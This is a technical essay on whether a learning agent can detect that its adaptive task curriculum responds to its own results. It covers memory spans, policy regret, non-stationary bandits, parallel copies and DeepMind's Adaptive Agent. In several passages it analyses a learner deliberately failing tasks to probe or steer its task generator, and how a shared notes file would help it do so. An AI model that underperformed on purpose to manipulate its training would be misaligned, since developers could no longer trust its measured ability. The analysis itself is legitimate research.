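An attention-based network, or Transformer, keeps a separate record of each step instead of compressing them all into one state. At each new step, it combines the earlier records, weighting each by its relevance to the current step. It caches the activations, or internal values, it computed for earlier steps so that it doesn't have to recompute them. In Wang, Xue and colleagues' full-history Transformer, the cache grew by about 6 kilobytes per step and reached 24.58 megabytes after 4,000 steps. At that rate, the cache for a robot that takes ten steps a second would reach about 5 gigabytes in a day.

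Designers often limit how much an attention-based agent must store and process by keeping only a window of recent steps. The agent's memory can extend further back than the window, because each cached activation can carry information from the steps that were in the window when the network computed it. In a three-layer network with a 40-step window, the output could in principle depend on an input from 117 steps earlier.

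Raw experience fills a context window quickly because most of it has nothing to do with the generator. At 500 steps per task, 56 tasks take up 28,000 steps, and the network has to store all of them to preserve evidence about the generator that would fit in three bytes.

### How far back a learner has to remember

Ni, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, give exact definitions of how much history matters:

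- The reward memory length is the smallest number of recent steps that predicts the expected reward as well as the full history does.
- The transition memory length is the smallest number that predicts the next observation as well as the full history does.
- The policy memory length is the smallest number that determines the policy's action probabilities.

Their Theorem 1 applies to the optimal policy that needs the least memory:

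policy memory length ≤ max(reward memory length, transition memory length).

If a learner already knows its generator's rule, the transition memory length depends on which past results the rule uses. A rule that uses only the latest result requires the learner to look back to the end of the previous task. One that uses the success rate over the last twenty tasks may require it to look back 10,000 steps, if each task takes 500. If the learner doesn't know the rule, every earlier task is evidence about what comes next, so the transition memory length covers the whole run.

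The theorem gives an upper limit, but the actual requirement can be much lower. Ni and colleagues' examples include simulated robots that receive all their reward at the end of a 1,000-step attempt. The reward depends on the whole attempt, but the best action depends only on the current state, so the policy memory length is 1. Similarly, a learner may do best by solving every task as well as it can, whatever the generator does, in which case it would have no use for a record of past tasks. The definitions also leave out memory capacity, as Ni and colleagues acknowledge, so a learner may need evidence from a whole run but only 24 bits to store it.

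### Memory and credit assignment

Ni and colleagues distinguish memory from credit assignment, which means working out how an action affects later rewards. They define a task's credit assignment length as the number of steps it takes, in the worst case, for the best action to earn more total reward than the alternatives.

In the Passive T-Maze, the agent sees at the start which way to turn at the end of a long corridor. It must remember this until it gets there, but any step that doesn't take it forward brings an immediate penalty, so the credit assignment length is 1. Transformer agents solved the maze at every length tested, from 50 to 1,500 steps. LSTM agents began to fail at 250 steps, where they did worse than the best memoryless policy, although they had only one bit to remember.

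In the Active T-Maze, the information the agent needs is one step behind the starting point, so the agent must first move away from the goal. It is rewarded for doing so only at the end of the corridor. Transformer and LSTM agents both failed at 250 steps. The Transformer agents had already remembered information for that long in the passive maze, and they did reach the end of the corridor in the active one, so Ni and colleagues concluded that credit assignment was the obstacle. Transformers did better than LSTMs at around 100 steps, and adding layers helped up to about that length, but neither type of agent solved the longer mazes.

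A learner that could gain from influencing its generator would face the same difficulty. Suppose it loses 1 point by deliberately failing a 500-step task, but the next few tasks become easier and it earns 0.4 points more on each. It recovers the lost point only after three more tasks, about 1,500 steps later. With enough memory, the learner could detect that easier tasks follow failures. To learn to fail on purpose, it would also need training that connects the extra points with a failure three tasks earlier. Deliberately failing to probe the generator involves a similar delay, because the learner benefits only after using what it found out.

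Learning what to store can also be difficult when an agent repeatedly rewrites a single summary, because the training signal has to pass back through every rewrite between storing information and using it. *Memo* (2025) reports that such agents can do reasonably well in the end, but typically need much more training. *Memo*'s own method keeps all its earlier summaries, so its memory grows over time.

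### Agents and context lengths in 2025 and 2026

When Ni and colleagues published their results, they believed 1,500 steps was the longest memory any reinforcement learning agent had needed to solve a task. A year later, Elawady and colleagues published ReLIC, a method for in-context reinforcement learning over 64,000 steps. That would be enough for 128 tasks of 500 steps each, if nothing cleared the memory between tasks.

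Wang, Xue and colleagues tested agents that keep their memory as the task changes. The agents repeatedly searched a dark room for a hidden key and then a door. In training, each room lasted 500 steps, and the agents started each one with an empty memory. In the tests, the agents ran for 4,000 steps with fixed weights and without a reset. The table shows how many doors they reached per 500 steps, measured over the last 500 steps when the room stayed the same and over all the later rooms when it changed.

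| Agent | Memory after 4,000 steps | Same room throughout | New room every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten summary and buffer | 249.9 KB | 46.0 | 9.4 |
| GRU | 3.1 KB | 40.6 | 1.6 |
| Full-history Transformer | 24.58 MB | 28.2 | 0.8 |
| *Memo* | 3.24 MB | 10.6 | 0.5 |
| Buffer only, at most 32 steps | 249.9 KB | 2.9 | 1.9 |

When the room changed, the full-history Transformer still had a record of every earlier room, but it did worse than the agent that remembered at most 32 steps. It also declined when the room stayed the same, so part of the reason may be that its history was now up to eight times longer than in training. A record of several tasks didn't help agents that had trained on only one task at a time. Agents are still usually trained this way, and Grigsby and colleagues describe a meta-learner's context as its record of attempts at the current task.

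Recurrent designs also did well in several other recent comparisons. In the Endless T-Maze, Shchendrigin and colleagues' LSTM agents scored perfectly in 13 of 16 settings. A Transformer with cached states succeeded in only 4 per cent of runs with five corridors of random length, but it also succeeded in only about half with a single corridor, so replacing old cues was probably not its main problem. Shchendrigin and colleagues suspect that infrequent rewards made its training unstable. In the same maze, *ALER* (2026) reports perfect scores for S5, a state-space model, in all eight settings with random corridor lengths.

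Beaussant and Mounsif (2025), in *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba*, trained sequence models to imitate how a reinforcement learning algorithm improves over many attempts at a task. Mamba outperformed a Transformer of similar size on all four simulated robot tasks. Longer contexts generally helped on the harder tasks. On one of them, where a robot had to run at an unknown speed, Mamba learned effectively only when its context spanned the whole training history, with one in every eight attempts included.

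Language models that work as agents can have much longer windows. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists a window of a million tokens for its recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 200,000 for its other models. Instructions, tool results, images and the model's reasoning all take up space in the window. Complete transcripts of 56 tasks would fit into a million tokens only if they averaged no more than about 17,900 tokens each, or about 3,600 with the smaller window. An agent that spends hours reading files and running programs could easily use more than that on a single task.

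Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall get worse as the number of tokens grows, even within the context window. For long conversations, it recommends compaction, which replaces earlier parts with a summary. Developers can also delete old tool results and reasoning. If the learner's result on a task appeared only in the deleted text, it is lost unless the summary mentions it.

A model's memory span depends on how it is deployed as well as which model it is. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists a 500,000-token window for Claude Opus 4.8 in the company's chat product, half the window developers get through the programming interface. Developers also decide whether each new task continues the previous conversation or starts with an empty context.

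An agent can work with a very small window if it writes good notes. *ERA* (2025) describes agents built on models that process both images and text. At each step, the agent sees only its instructions, the current image, its latest reasoning, its last action and the environment's response to that action, so its latest reasoning has to include anything it will need from earlier steps. These notes work much like a recurrent state written in words. An agent could keep the four counts in a single line of such notes for thousands of tasks, as long as it copied and updated them correctly each time.

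## Comparing the learner's memory span with the generator's response time

The 0.7/0.3 generator takes about 56 tasks to detect, and the length of each task turns that number into a memory requirement. A learner's evidence comes in pairs, a result and the later task that it affected, and a pair is useful only if the learner still remembers the result when the task arrives. Its memory span therefore has to satisfy

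memory span ≥ (tasks needed as evidence × steps per task) + response time,

where the response time is the number of steps between a result and the generator's reaction to it.

At 900 steps per task, 56 tasks take 50,400 steps. A window of 1,800 steps is only two tasks long, so at best it covers the end of one task, the whole of the next and most of a third, which makes two pairs. If both pairs fit the responsive pattern, the odds rise from even to 1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96 to 1, a probability of 66 per cent, but a fair coin would also produce two matches a quarter of the time. After that, the learner loses an old pair for every new one it gains, so it never has more than two pairs to judge from, however many tasks it sees.

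A recurrent agent that is never reset, or an agent that keeps notes, can meet the requirement without a long context window by storing only the four counts.

### Fast, delayed and slow generators

Suppose the learner's span is 60 tasks, or 54,000 steps, and the generator applies the 0.7/0.3 rule to the result from some number of tasks ago. The longer this delay, the fewer results the learner has in memory together with the generator's response to them.

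| Response time | Complete pairs in memory | Typical odds in favour of a response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 task | 59 | 128 to 1 |
| 30 tasks | 30 | 12 to 1 |
| 58 tasks | 2 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 60 tasks or more | 0 | Even |

When the generator's response time is much shorter than the learner's memory span, the learner remembers dozens of results along with the generator's responses to them. As the response time approaches the length of the span, the learner forgets each result just as the generator responds to it. The learner still sees its tasks get harder and easier, but it cannot connect these changes to anything it remembers, so it cannot distinguish them from random ones.

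These odds assume that the learner knows the delay. If it considers 30 delays equally likely, the correct one starts with probability 1/30. Making up for that takes another ln 30 ≈ 3.4 nats of evidence, or about 41 tasks. A delay therefore increases the evidence the learner needs, as well as reducing how much is available.

Some generators react far more slowly than this. Suppose a replay generator stores 4,000 mazes and uses them about equally often. A maze that the learner fails comes back after about 4,000 tasks, or 3.6 million steps. A teacher network that changes a little with each training update may take as long to shift its choices noticeably. Over 60 tasks, such a generator's probabilities hardly change, so it looks to the learner like a fixed random sampler.

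The learner might still notice that the tasks suit its ability, because the generator matched them to older results and the learner's ability may not have changed much since. However, a well-planned schedule could produce the same match. To tell an adaptive generator from such a schedule, the learner would need to remember a time when its results were different and compare the tasks that followed with its current ones.

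### Adversaries with limited memory

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, studied how well a player can do when its opponent reacts to past actions. In each of *T* rounds, the player chooses an action and suffers a loss between 0 and 1. It sees that loss and nothing else. The adversary sets the loss in round *t* with a function *fₜ* that can depend on all the player's actions so far. The paper distinguishes adversaries by how far back this dependence goes:

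- An oblivious adversary's losses depend only on the current action, though they can differ from round to round.
- An *m*-memory-bounded adversary's losses depend on the current action and the *m* actions before it.
- A general adaptive adversary's losses can depend on every action since the start.

If each task is a round and the learner's way of behaving on it is an action, a scheduled generator is oblivious. A generator that uses the last result to choose between an easy pile and a hard pile has a memory of one, and one that uses the success rate over the last twenty tasks has a memory of twenty. The generator that adds a wall after each success and removes one after each failure has unbounded memory despite its simple rule, because the number of walls depends on every result since the first maze.

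Regret, the usual measure of a player's performance, is a poor measure against an adversary that reacts to the player's actions. It compares the player's loss with the loss another action would have incurred in the same rounds, but assumes the adversary would still have responded to the player's actual actions. Arora and colleagues describe a player that finds an action to which the adversary always responds by assigning every action a loss of 1 in the next round. If the player repeats that action forever, it incurs a loss of 1 in every round after the first, but its regret stays small because every other action would have had the same loss in those rounds.

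They propose policy regret instead:

policy regret = E[Σ *fₜ*(*X₁*, …, *Xₜ*)] − min over *y* of Σ *fₜ*(*y*, …, *y*).

The first term is the player's expected total loss. The second is the total loss from playing the best single action *y* throughout, with the adversary reacting to that action. Against an oblivious adversary, the two kinds of regret are equal.

Their first theorem states that for every player there is an adaptive adversary that makes policy regret grow in proportion to *T*. In the proof, *y* is any action that the player chooses in the first round with probability *p* > 0. The adversary sets the loss to 0 in the first round. In every later round, it sets the loss to 1 if the player's first action was *y* and 0 otherwise, whatever the player does later. The player's expected loss is about *pT*, while a player that always chose some other action would have lost nothing. With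 two actions, one has a probability of at least a half, so the adversary can force an average loss of about 0.5 per round.

A generator could likewise use the first task as a placement test and then send only hard tasks or only easy ones. Even a learner with perfect memory would have only one pair as evidence, its result on the first task and the kind of task that followed, because every later task is predictable from the second. So no memory span is long enough to detect this response in a single run.

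Arora and colleagues also describe an adversary that copies the internal calculations of EXP3, a standard bandit algorithm that keeps a probability for each action. The adversary sets each action's loss equal to the probability EXP3 currently gives it. This drives EXP3 towards choosing uniformly at random, with a total loss proportional to *T*. Sticking to any one action would lead to a far smaller total loss.

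### Holding an action for longer than the adversary remembers

Players can do better against an adversary with bounded memory. Arora and colleagues take any algorithm whose ordinary regret over *J* rounds is at most *R*(*J*), and have it repeat each chosen action for a batch of τ rounds. At the end of the batch, the algorithm receives the average loss as if it came from a single round. If τ > *m*, the policy regret compared with any constant action is at most

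τ*R*(*T*/τ) + *Tm*/τ + τ.

The first term is the algorithm's ordinary regret over *T*/τ batches, multiplied by the length of a batch. The second arises because the adversary's memory still contains actions from earlier batches during the first *m* rounds of each batch, and the algorithm can lose up to one point in each of those rounds. The third covers any rounds left over after the last full batch. Longer batches shrink the second term but give the algorithm fewer chances to learn.

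For EXP3, the best compromise on batch length makes policy regret grow as *T*^(2/3). With two actions and a million rounds, the paper's formula gives batches of about 47 rounds. Against an adversary with a memory of 20, the bound on policy regret is about 0.45 per round, which is a weak guarantee. With a billion rounds, the batches grow to about 469 rounds and the bound falls to 0.045 per round.

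Arora and colleagues didn't know whether another method could beat these rates. Feng and Loh (2018) partly answered this question in *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries*. They proved that an adversary with a memory of one can force policy regret to grow as *T*^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor, even if the player sees the loss of every action after each round.

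*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) applies the idea to whole attempts, which makes it easier to use for tasks. Its adversary responds to the learner's policies in the last *m* attempts, so once the learner has used the same policy for *m* attempts in a row, the response stays the same until the policy changes.

A learner whose generator takes 20 tasks to respond could therefore work cautiously for a batch of 40 tasks, ignore the first 20 and average its rewards over the rest, then do the same for a second batch while working fast. The comparison takes 80 tasks, or 72,000 steps. The learner needs to store only a couple of averages and a counter, but it has to keep them for the whole comparison. An 1,800-step window would contain only the last two tasks of a batch.

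The theorem doesn't cover many real generators because their memory is unbounded. Replay scores can persist for thousands of tasks, and a teacher's weights depend on its whole training history. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, proved that efficient learning is impossible in general if the opponent has unbounded memory or changes how it responds over time. Even with bounded memory and a fixed rule, learning is hard if the player has very many strategies to choose from. Their positive result requires the opponent to respond similarly to similar strategies. A generator that adjusts difficulty smoothly might meet this requirement, but one with a sharp pass mark might not.

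These are worst-case results, and some unbounded memories do little harm. If a learner on the wall-counting generator fails ten mazes on purpose and then tries its best again, the number of walls soon climbs back to its limit. Arora and colleagues cite Ryabko and Hutter's result that environments that allow rapid recovery from mistakes are learnable in the long run.

A player can achieve low policy regret without detecting that its adversary adapts. The batched algorithm runs the same way against an oblivious adversary, and never estimates *m* or tests whether the adversary reacts. If the designer knows *m* and discards the first *m* losses of each batch, the remaining losses depend only on the action in that batch. The algorithm inside the batches then can't distinguish an adaptive adversary from an oblivious one. The batched algorithm does choose actions partly for their effect on later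 losses, which satisfies the second half of the earlier definition of tracking, but it has no way to predict its next task.

Detection doesn't guarantee low regret either. A learner told in advance about the placement test would fully understand its situation after the second task but could do nothing about it. The proof requires τ > *m*. A player with shorter batches might still do well, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

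### How long the pattern has to last

A generator that changes while the learner is gathering evidence can also make that evidence out of date. Lyu and Xu (2026), in *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent*, study a player that practises a strategy against a learning opponent and must decide when to stop practising and rely on it. In their example game, two sides take turns removing one or two stones from a pile, and the side that empties it wins. The opponent makes a mistake at a certain position, but less often each time it gets there. The player's past wins therefore overstate its chance of winning the next game.

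The player wants a strategy that will win its next game with probability at least *q*, and accepts a probability ε of choosing one that has already fallen below *q*. If the strategy starts out better than *q* by a margin Δ, the number of practice games needed is of the order of

*q*(1 − *q*)/(εΔ²),

and the margin has to last for about that many games. Lyu and Xu prove that both conditions are necessary, up to constant factors. For a target of 60 per cent, a margin of 5 points and an ε of 0.05, the formula gives 1,920 games, though the constants in the theorems leave a range from 120 to about 125,000. If the player only had to guard against opponents that never change, the corresponding figure would be about 290.

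The extra games are necessary because the opponent can change after the last practice game, when the player can no longer detect it. If the opponent could predict when practice would end, it could wait until then to correct its mistake. The player therefore has to use a private random number to choose the stopping point from many possible games.

One of their tests used recorded games of rock-paper-scissors between people and a bot that learns how its opponent moves from one choice to the next. The method took over from round 100 of each match and looked for a strategy that would win at least 55 per cent of the time. With 80 more rounds, it chose a strategy that still met the target in 8.81 per cent of replays. With 200, this fell to 1.55 per cent. The extra rounds lengthened the first screening stage from 2 rounds to 32, which gave the bot time to learn the strategy being screened.

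Lyu and Xu's player is trying to predict whether a strategy will still work, not whether the opponent responds at all. But the same time limit applies to a learner studying its generator. If the learner needs 50,400 steps to identify a rule, the generator has to keep that rule for about that long, or the early evidence will describe a rule it no longer uses.

### When a longer memory hurts

Suppose the 0.7/0.3 generator follows its rule for 500 tasks and then reverses it, sending harder tasks mostly after failures. A learner that compares the old rule with a fair coin gains 0.082 nats of evidence for the old rule per task before the change and loses about 0.257 per task after it. How fast the learner gives up the old rule depends on how much of the record it keeps.

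| Record kept | Typical odds for the old rule before the change | Tasks before the odds are even again |
|---|---|---|
| Last 15 tasks | 3.4 to 1 | 4 |
| Last 60 tasks | 139 to 1 | 15 |
| All 500 tasks | About 7 × 10¹⁷ to 1 | 160 |

The learner that keeps the full record has the highest confidence before the change and takes the longest to recover after it. The learner that remembers 15 tasks recovers almost immediately, but its confidence stays low throughout.

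Researchers have studied this trade-off in bandits whose rewards change, using algorithms that consider only a sliding window of recent rounds. A window contains data from a single phase only when a full window length has passed since the last change (*Sliding-Window Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Settings*, 2024). If a generator changes its rule every 50 tasks, a 60-task window always mixes at least two rules. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2008) gives a formula for the best window when the number of changes is known. For rewards between 0 and 1, the best window is proportional to √(*T* log *T*/Υ), where *T* is the number of rounds and Υ is the number of changes, so four times as many changes halve the window. Over 10,000 rounds, the best window is about 303 rounds for four changes and 152 for sixteen.

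A learner usually doesn't know how often its generator will change. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (2025) proves that for one common sliding-window algorithm, no fixed window length achieves the best possible growth in regret over all problems with at most one change. A window short enough to drop misleading data soon after a change also discards useful data when nothing changes.

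Change-point detection keeps the whole record until recent data no longer fit it, then starts afresh, so the record has no fixed length. In the example above, an observer that knew both rules and suspected a switch at task 500 would need about 14 tasks to reach odds of 100 to 1 that the switch had happened. It would need more if it didn't know when to expect the switch or what the new rule would be. The method also requires enough memory to keep the old rule for comparison.

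*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys what happens to in-context learners when the environment changes while their weights stay fixed and their context grows. It uses the term "context inertia" for an agent that observes new rewards but changes its behaviour late because a long history outweighs them. To test for this, the paper suggests varying the amount of old history while keeping the new evidence the same. If recovery takes longer with more old history, the agent is relying too much on that history. The opposite fault is over-forgetting, where an agent discards experience that becomes useful again when an earlier phase returns.

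Run and Ding argue that lengthening an agent's context therefore has an ambiguous effect, since it adds both useful and obsolete evidence. They also point out that a model trained on data in which old evidence always stays valid learns to keep relying on it. Their survey leaves out changes caused by other agents' strategies, so it covers generators that change but provides little information about those that respond to the learner.

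Training can also make a network forget without any reset. Qin, Jiang and Zhu (2026), in *Learning to Adapt*, analysed a simplified attention network that predicts the output of a drifting function from earlier examples. Standard linear attention gives every past example the same weight. A gated version multiplies an example's weight by a learned factor at each later step, and had lower error on drifting functions. This helps within a task but could erase evidence about the generator. With a factor of 0.999 per step, a result keeps about 41 per cent of its weight after one 900-step task and about 0.01 per cent after ten. The result might still be in the context by then, but it would have almost no influence on what the learner does.

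An agent can keep up with changing tasks without considering its own effect on them. *Wavelet Predictive Representations for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for tracking sequences of tasks that change at several speeds, but each new task depends only on earlier tasks, not on the agent's results. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) ranks methods for dealing with adapting opponents by sophistication. "Forget" is second of five levels, just above ignoring the change and below methods that learn a model of the opponent. A learner with a well-chosen window could perform well with an adaptive generator and still be at this second level.

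### Dilution across parallel copies

Developers often train many copies of an agent at once. A generator may then respond to their average result, which makes its response to any one copy much harder to detect. Suppose the chance of a harder task rises linearly with the fraction of copies that succeed, from 0.3 when none do to 0.7 when all do. With a single copy, this is the 0.7/0.3 generator. With 100 copies that each succeed half the time, independently of one another, one copy's result changes the average by 0.01. The chance of a harder task is then 0.502 after that copy succeeds and 0.498 after it fails, averaged over the other copies' results.

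The evidence per task depends on the square of this gap. One copy's effect falls a hundredfold, so its evidence per task falls about ten-thousandfold, from 0.082 to 0.000008 nats. The number of practice games in Lyu and Xu's formula likewise depends on the square of the margin.

| Copies in the average | Chance of a harder task after success / failure | Tasks for odds of 100 to 1 | Steps at 900 per task |
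|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 / 0.3 | 56 | 50,400 |
| 10 | 0.52 / 0.48 | 5,800 | 5.2 million |
| 100 | 0.502 / 0.498 | 576,000 | 518 million |

A replay generator can spread its response across copies in another way. If 100 copies share one store of mazes, a failure may raise a maze's priority as much as with a single learner, but the copy that failed has only about a 1 per cent chance of being the next to get it.

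Dilution is weaker if the copies tend to succeed and fail together for reasons that their tasks don't reveal, such as a weight update that makes all of them worse. Each copy's result then helps predict the others'. With a correlation of 0.1 between any two copies, the 576,000 tasks fall to about 4,850. However, the copy would detect that the generator responds to something the copies have in common. If it failed a task on purpose while the others performed as usual, it would still change the chance of a harder task by only 0.004.

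The calculation also assumes that each copy sees only its own results. Suppose the generator uses the average to set the chance of a harder task, then draws each copy's next task separately. An observer with the results and tasks of all 100 copies would collect about 0.08 nats per round, because the 100 separate draws make up for how little the average moves. It would need about 58 rounds, nearly the same number as a single learner with its own generator. A log or notes file that all the copies can read would therefore undo most of the dilution.

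## What DeepMind's Adaptive Agent could and could not see of its curriculum

DeepMind trained its Adaptive Agent (AdA) with two adaptive task generators. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* describes the generators' settings and the agent's inputs and memory in enough detail to work out how much of its curriculum AdA could have noticed.

### XLand 2.0 and the training loop

AdA acts in XLand 2.0, a simulated 3D world that it sees through a first-person camera. Each task has a layout of terrain and objects, a goal such as holding a black cube, and sometimes a second player. AdA receives the goal in coded form and earns reward for as long as the goal condition holds. Often the object it needs doesn't exist yet and has to be made using production rules. For example, a rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when they come close together. Many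 tasks hide some or all of these rules, so AdA has to discover them by trying combinations. Some rules are dead ends that destroy an object it needs.

DeepMind prepared a pool of tasks before training, 25 billion of them in the largest version, and the generators chose only from that pool. Each attempt at a task lasts 10 to 40 seconds. The Adaptive Agent (AdA) acts 7.5 times a second, so an attempt takes 75 to 300 steps. A task block has one to six attempts. Between attempts, the world returns to its starting state but AdA keeps its memory. After the last attempt, the training program clears the memory and a new block begins.

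The agent's memory is a Transformer-XL, an attention-based network, with six layers that each cache 300 past steps. In theory it can use information from up to 6 × 300 = 1,800 steps back, the length of the longest block. It can directly look up only the last 300 steps, the length of one long attempt.

At each step AdA also receives its last action and reward, any visible rules, the time left in the attempt and the number of attempts left in the block. None of its inputs describe earlier tasks, its scores on them or the reason the generator chose the current task.

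### No-op filtering

The first generator tests each candidate task before AdA trains on it. It compares AdA with a "no-op" policy, which does nothing at all:

1. The generator draws a candidate task from the pool.
2. The current version of AdA makes ten separate single-attempt runs at it, and so does the no-op policy. The training program learns nothing from these runs.
3. The generator rejects the task if AdA does too well, which means reaching a threshold score in more than five of its ten runs. The threshold is 0.4 of the attempt's duration.
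4. It also rejects the task if AdA's scores hardly vary, if doing nothing scores too well, or if AdA does no better or worse than the no-op policy. To count as different, AdA must beat the no-op policy's best score at least once or fall below its worst score at least three times, in each case by a small margin.
5. If the task passes, AdA trains on it for 30 blocks, each with the full number of attempts.

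The filter screens out easy tasks more strictly than hard ones. If AdA has a 50 per cent chance of reaching the threshold on each run, the task passes step 3 about 62 per cent of the time. If the chance is 90 per cent, it passes about 0.16 per cent of the time. On a hard task where AdA beats the no-op policy in only one run in a hundred, it still has about a 10 per cent chance of doing so at least once during the test.

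The task generator is adaptive because a more capable AdA gets different tasks. But the results it uses come from the test runs, not from the blocks AdA trains on, so AdA's result on one training task affects which task passes next only by changing AdA's weights.

### Prioritised replay

The second generator is a version of robust replay, which trains the learner only on stored tasks. Its archive holds up to 1,000 tasks, and replay starts once it holds 900. With probability 0.2, the generator picks a task from the archive, and AdA trains on it for 30 attempts. Otherwise, the generator scores a new task from the pool. Once the archive is full, a new task is added only if its score is higher than the lowest score there. When picking from the archive, the generator favors tasks with high scores and tasks that AdA hasn't played for a long time.

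As in Jiang's original method, the score comes from errors in the learner's predictions of its future reward, *v*. For each step, the generator calculates

error = | *rₜ* + γ*vₜ₊₁* − *vₜ* |,

where *rₜ* is the reward and γ the discount on later rewards. The generator averages this over the last attempt in the block. Large errors in the first attempts may only mean that AdA is exploring, whereas large errors in the last attempt suggest that it still hasn't mastered the task. DeepMind found that scoring the last attempt worked better than scoring the first or averaging them all.

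Errors also tend to be smaller in the last attempt of a long block, so the generator takes each last-attempt error, subtracts the average for that attempt number, and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose last-attempt errors average 0.10 in two-attempt blocks and 0.06 in six-attempt blocks, with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.01. An error of 0.11 in a two-attempt block then scores 0.5, while a smaller error of 0.08 in a six-attempt block scores 2.

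AdA's inputs include its rewards but not this score.

### Other players

DeepMind also trained a version of AdA in which half the tasks had two players with the same goal. The second player came from a pool that started with a policy that acted at random. DeepMind added a snapshot of AdA to the pool every 500 million training frames, which would add about 140 snapshots over the run's 70 billion steps. The replay generator chose combinations of world, game and second player by the same prediction-error score.

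The co-players therefore became more capable as AdA did, but the interval between snapshots was hundreds of thousands of times AdA's memory span, so AdA could never have observed the pool improving. It could observe how one co-player behaved during a block. Each snapshot is a trained in-context learner, so if it kept its own working memory during the block, it could adapt to what AdA did. This adaptation would fit within AdA's memory span, but because it came from the co-player, AdA could not learn from it how the generator chooses tasks.

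On cooperative test tasks that one player could solve alone, two copies of AdA did far better than AdA with a partner acting at random. With more attempts, pairs began to divide the work. On one task, they learned to pass objects to each other over a wall in the right order.

### What AdA's working memory contained

The paper doesn't consider whether AdA could track its curriculum, but AdA couldn't do so in working memory, which is emptied before every block whether it solved the previous task or failed it. If its weights stay fixed, its earlier results can affect its behaviour only by affecting which task it gets.

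The Adaptive Agent's memory never contains both its result on one task and the task that came next. Without such pairs, the odds that its task generator is adaptive stay even no matter how many tasks it plays, and a larger memory wouldn't help.

The reset applies even when the task stays the same. Both generators spread many attempts at a task across several blocks. AdA starts each block as if it had never seen the task, so it can't detect the repetition either.

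Training updates could still leave traces of the curriculum in the weights, which the reset doesn't clear.

### What a single task could reveal

A task that passes the filter is neither trivial nor hopeless for the current AdA, so its difficulty is a clue to how the generator chose it. Suppose one in ten random tasks were of middling difficulty for AdA, and the generator sent only such tasks. If an observer knew this and watched AdA gradually solve one task, the observation would favor the generator over purely random sampling by 10 to 1. It wouldn't count against a fixed list of middling tasks or a well-matched schedule.

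AdA would also need information about how hard randomly chosen tasks are, but it trains only on tasks the generator has already selected, so its memory contains nothing to compare them with. Its weights might reflect what the selected tasks were typically like, for instance that almost all of them were solvable. That would help an agent decide whether to keep exploring after a failed first attempt, but the agent could learn it just as well from a fixed supply of solvable tasks.

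The complexity of a task is a second clue. DeepMind found that both generators favoured simple tasks early in training and more complex ones later, such as tasks with more rules to discover. Complexity rose because AdA improved, although neither generator aimed to increase it. An outside observer with DeepMind's training records could therefore roughly guess from a single task how capable AdA was when it received that task. Again, AdA could make that guess only if its weights had somehow preserved the relationship between complexity and capability.

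### What DeepMind's comparisons show about memory

DeepMind varied the parts of the system one at a time. It ran most of these comparisons with a single random seed, after finding that five agents trained with different seeds gave very similar results.

DeepMind compared three kinds of memory in networks of the same total size. The Transformer-XL performed best, and the plain GRU, a recurrent network, failed to adapt to new tasks. A GRU that could also look back at 64 stored activations, one from every eighth step, recovered most of the Transformer-XL's performance. The plain GRU more likely failed because it couldn't learn which details of a 3D scene to keep than because it lacked storage, since its state has more than enough room for the four counts that would track a simple generator. An agent has to learn which details to keep before it can keep useful records of several tasks.

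A second comparison varied the effective memory from 600 to 4,200 steps. Longer memories led to higher scores, especially on the tasks where agents did worst and when they had more attempts. Scores on five-attempt blocks, which last at most 1,500 steps, kept improving as memory grew from 1,800 to 4,200 steps, even though 1,800 could in theory already cover the whole block. DeepMind concluded that the network could use activations stored directly in the cache more easily than information passed on through the layers. AdA could therefore readily recall less than the 1,800-step figure suggests.

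A third comparison tested much longer blocks. Agents trained on one to six attempts stopped improving after about 13. DeepMind then trained with up to 24 attempts and extended the memory to 7,200 steps by caching only every fourth step and using a GRU to summarise the steps in between. This agent kept adapting in tests lasting more than half an hour. Increasing the number of training attempts had the larger effect and helped even without the longer memory, while the longer memory alone gave no improvement.

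That last result seems to conflict with the gains in the second comparison, where training also stopped at six attempts. The difference is probably that the second comparison increased the number of cached activations, from 100 up to 700, which gave AdA a more detailed record of blocks it already trained on. The third kept 300 activations but spread them over four times as many steps. This extended the record beyond any block AdA had trained on, and AdA had never learned to use experience from that far back.

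AdA also ignored some information it received. It always saw how many attempts were left, but its first-attempt scores were almost identical with one attempt and with eight, although an agent with eight might reasonably use the first to explore. DeepMind suggests that treating the first attempt the same way in both cases may be the best strategy in XLand 2.0. It also suggests that training may have discouraged AdA from sacrificing early reward, because AdA learned from the rewards of every attempt and valued later ones less. The same incentives would discourage it from failing a task on purpose to see what the generator did next.

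Both adaptive generators, replay and the filter, produced much better agents than uniform random sampling. Replay did better than the filter, especially when agents had many attempts. AdA therefore benefited from a curriculum that adapted to it, even though it had no working record of how the curriculum adapted.

### The human players

To compare AdA with people, DeepMind recruited 100 players for 30 hand-made tasks. The players first practised on 23 tasks of increasing difficulty. The median scores of the players and AdA rose at a similar pace with more attempts. The players' absolute scores may be too low because some of them reported lag.

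The human players remembered earlier tasks, so someone who had played a task with three attempts couldn't come to it fresh and play it again with eight. DeepMind therefore had each person play each task with only one number of attempts, gave everyone a different task order, and kept similar tasks apart. These precautions were meant to stop knowledge from one task affecting the scores on another.

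The players thus had a record of several tasks, which AdA lacked. But they had no adaptive generator to discover, because DeepMind had fixed each person's task order in advance. If the order had followed the 0.7/0.3 rule, an ideal observer who succeeded half the time would typically have reached odds of about 11 to 1 in favor of an adaptive generator after 30 tasks, which is suggestive but well short of 100 to 1.

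### What would have to change

The first change would be to stop clearing AdA's memory between tasks, but this alone would achieve little. At 900 steps per task, even the 7,200-step memory would hold only eight tasks, fewer than the 56 needed to detect the 0.7/0.3 generator.

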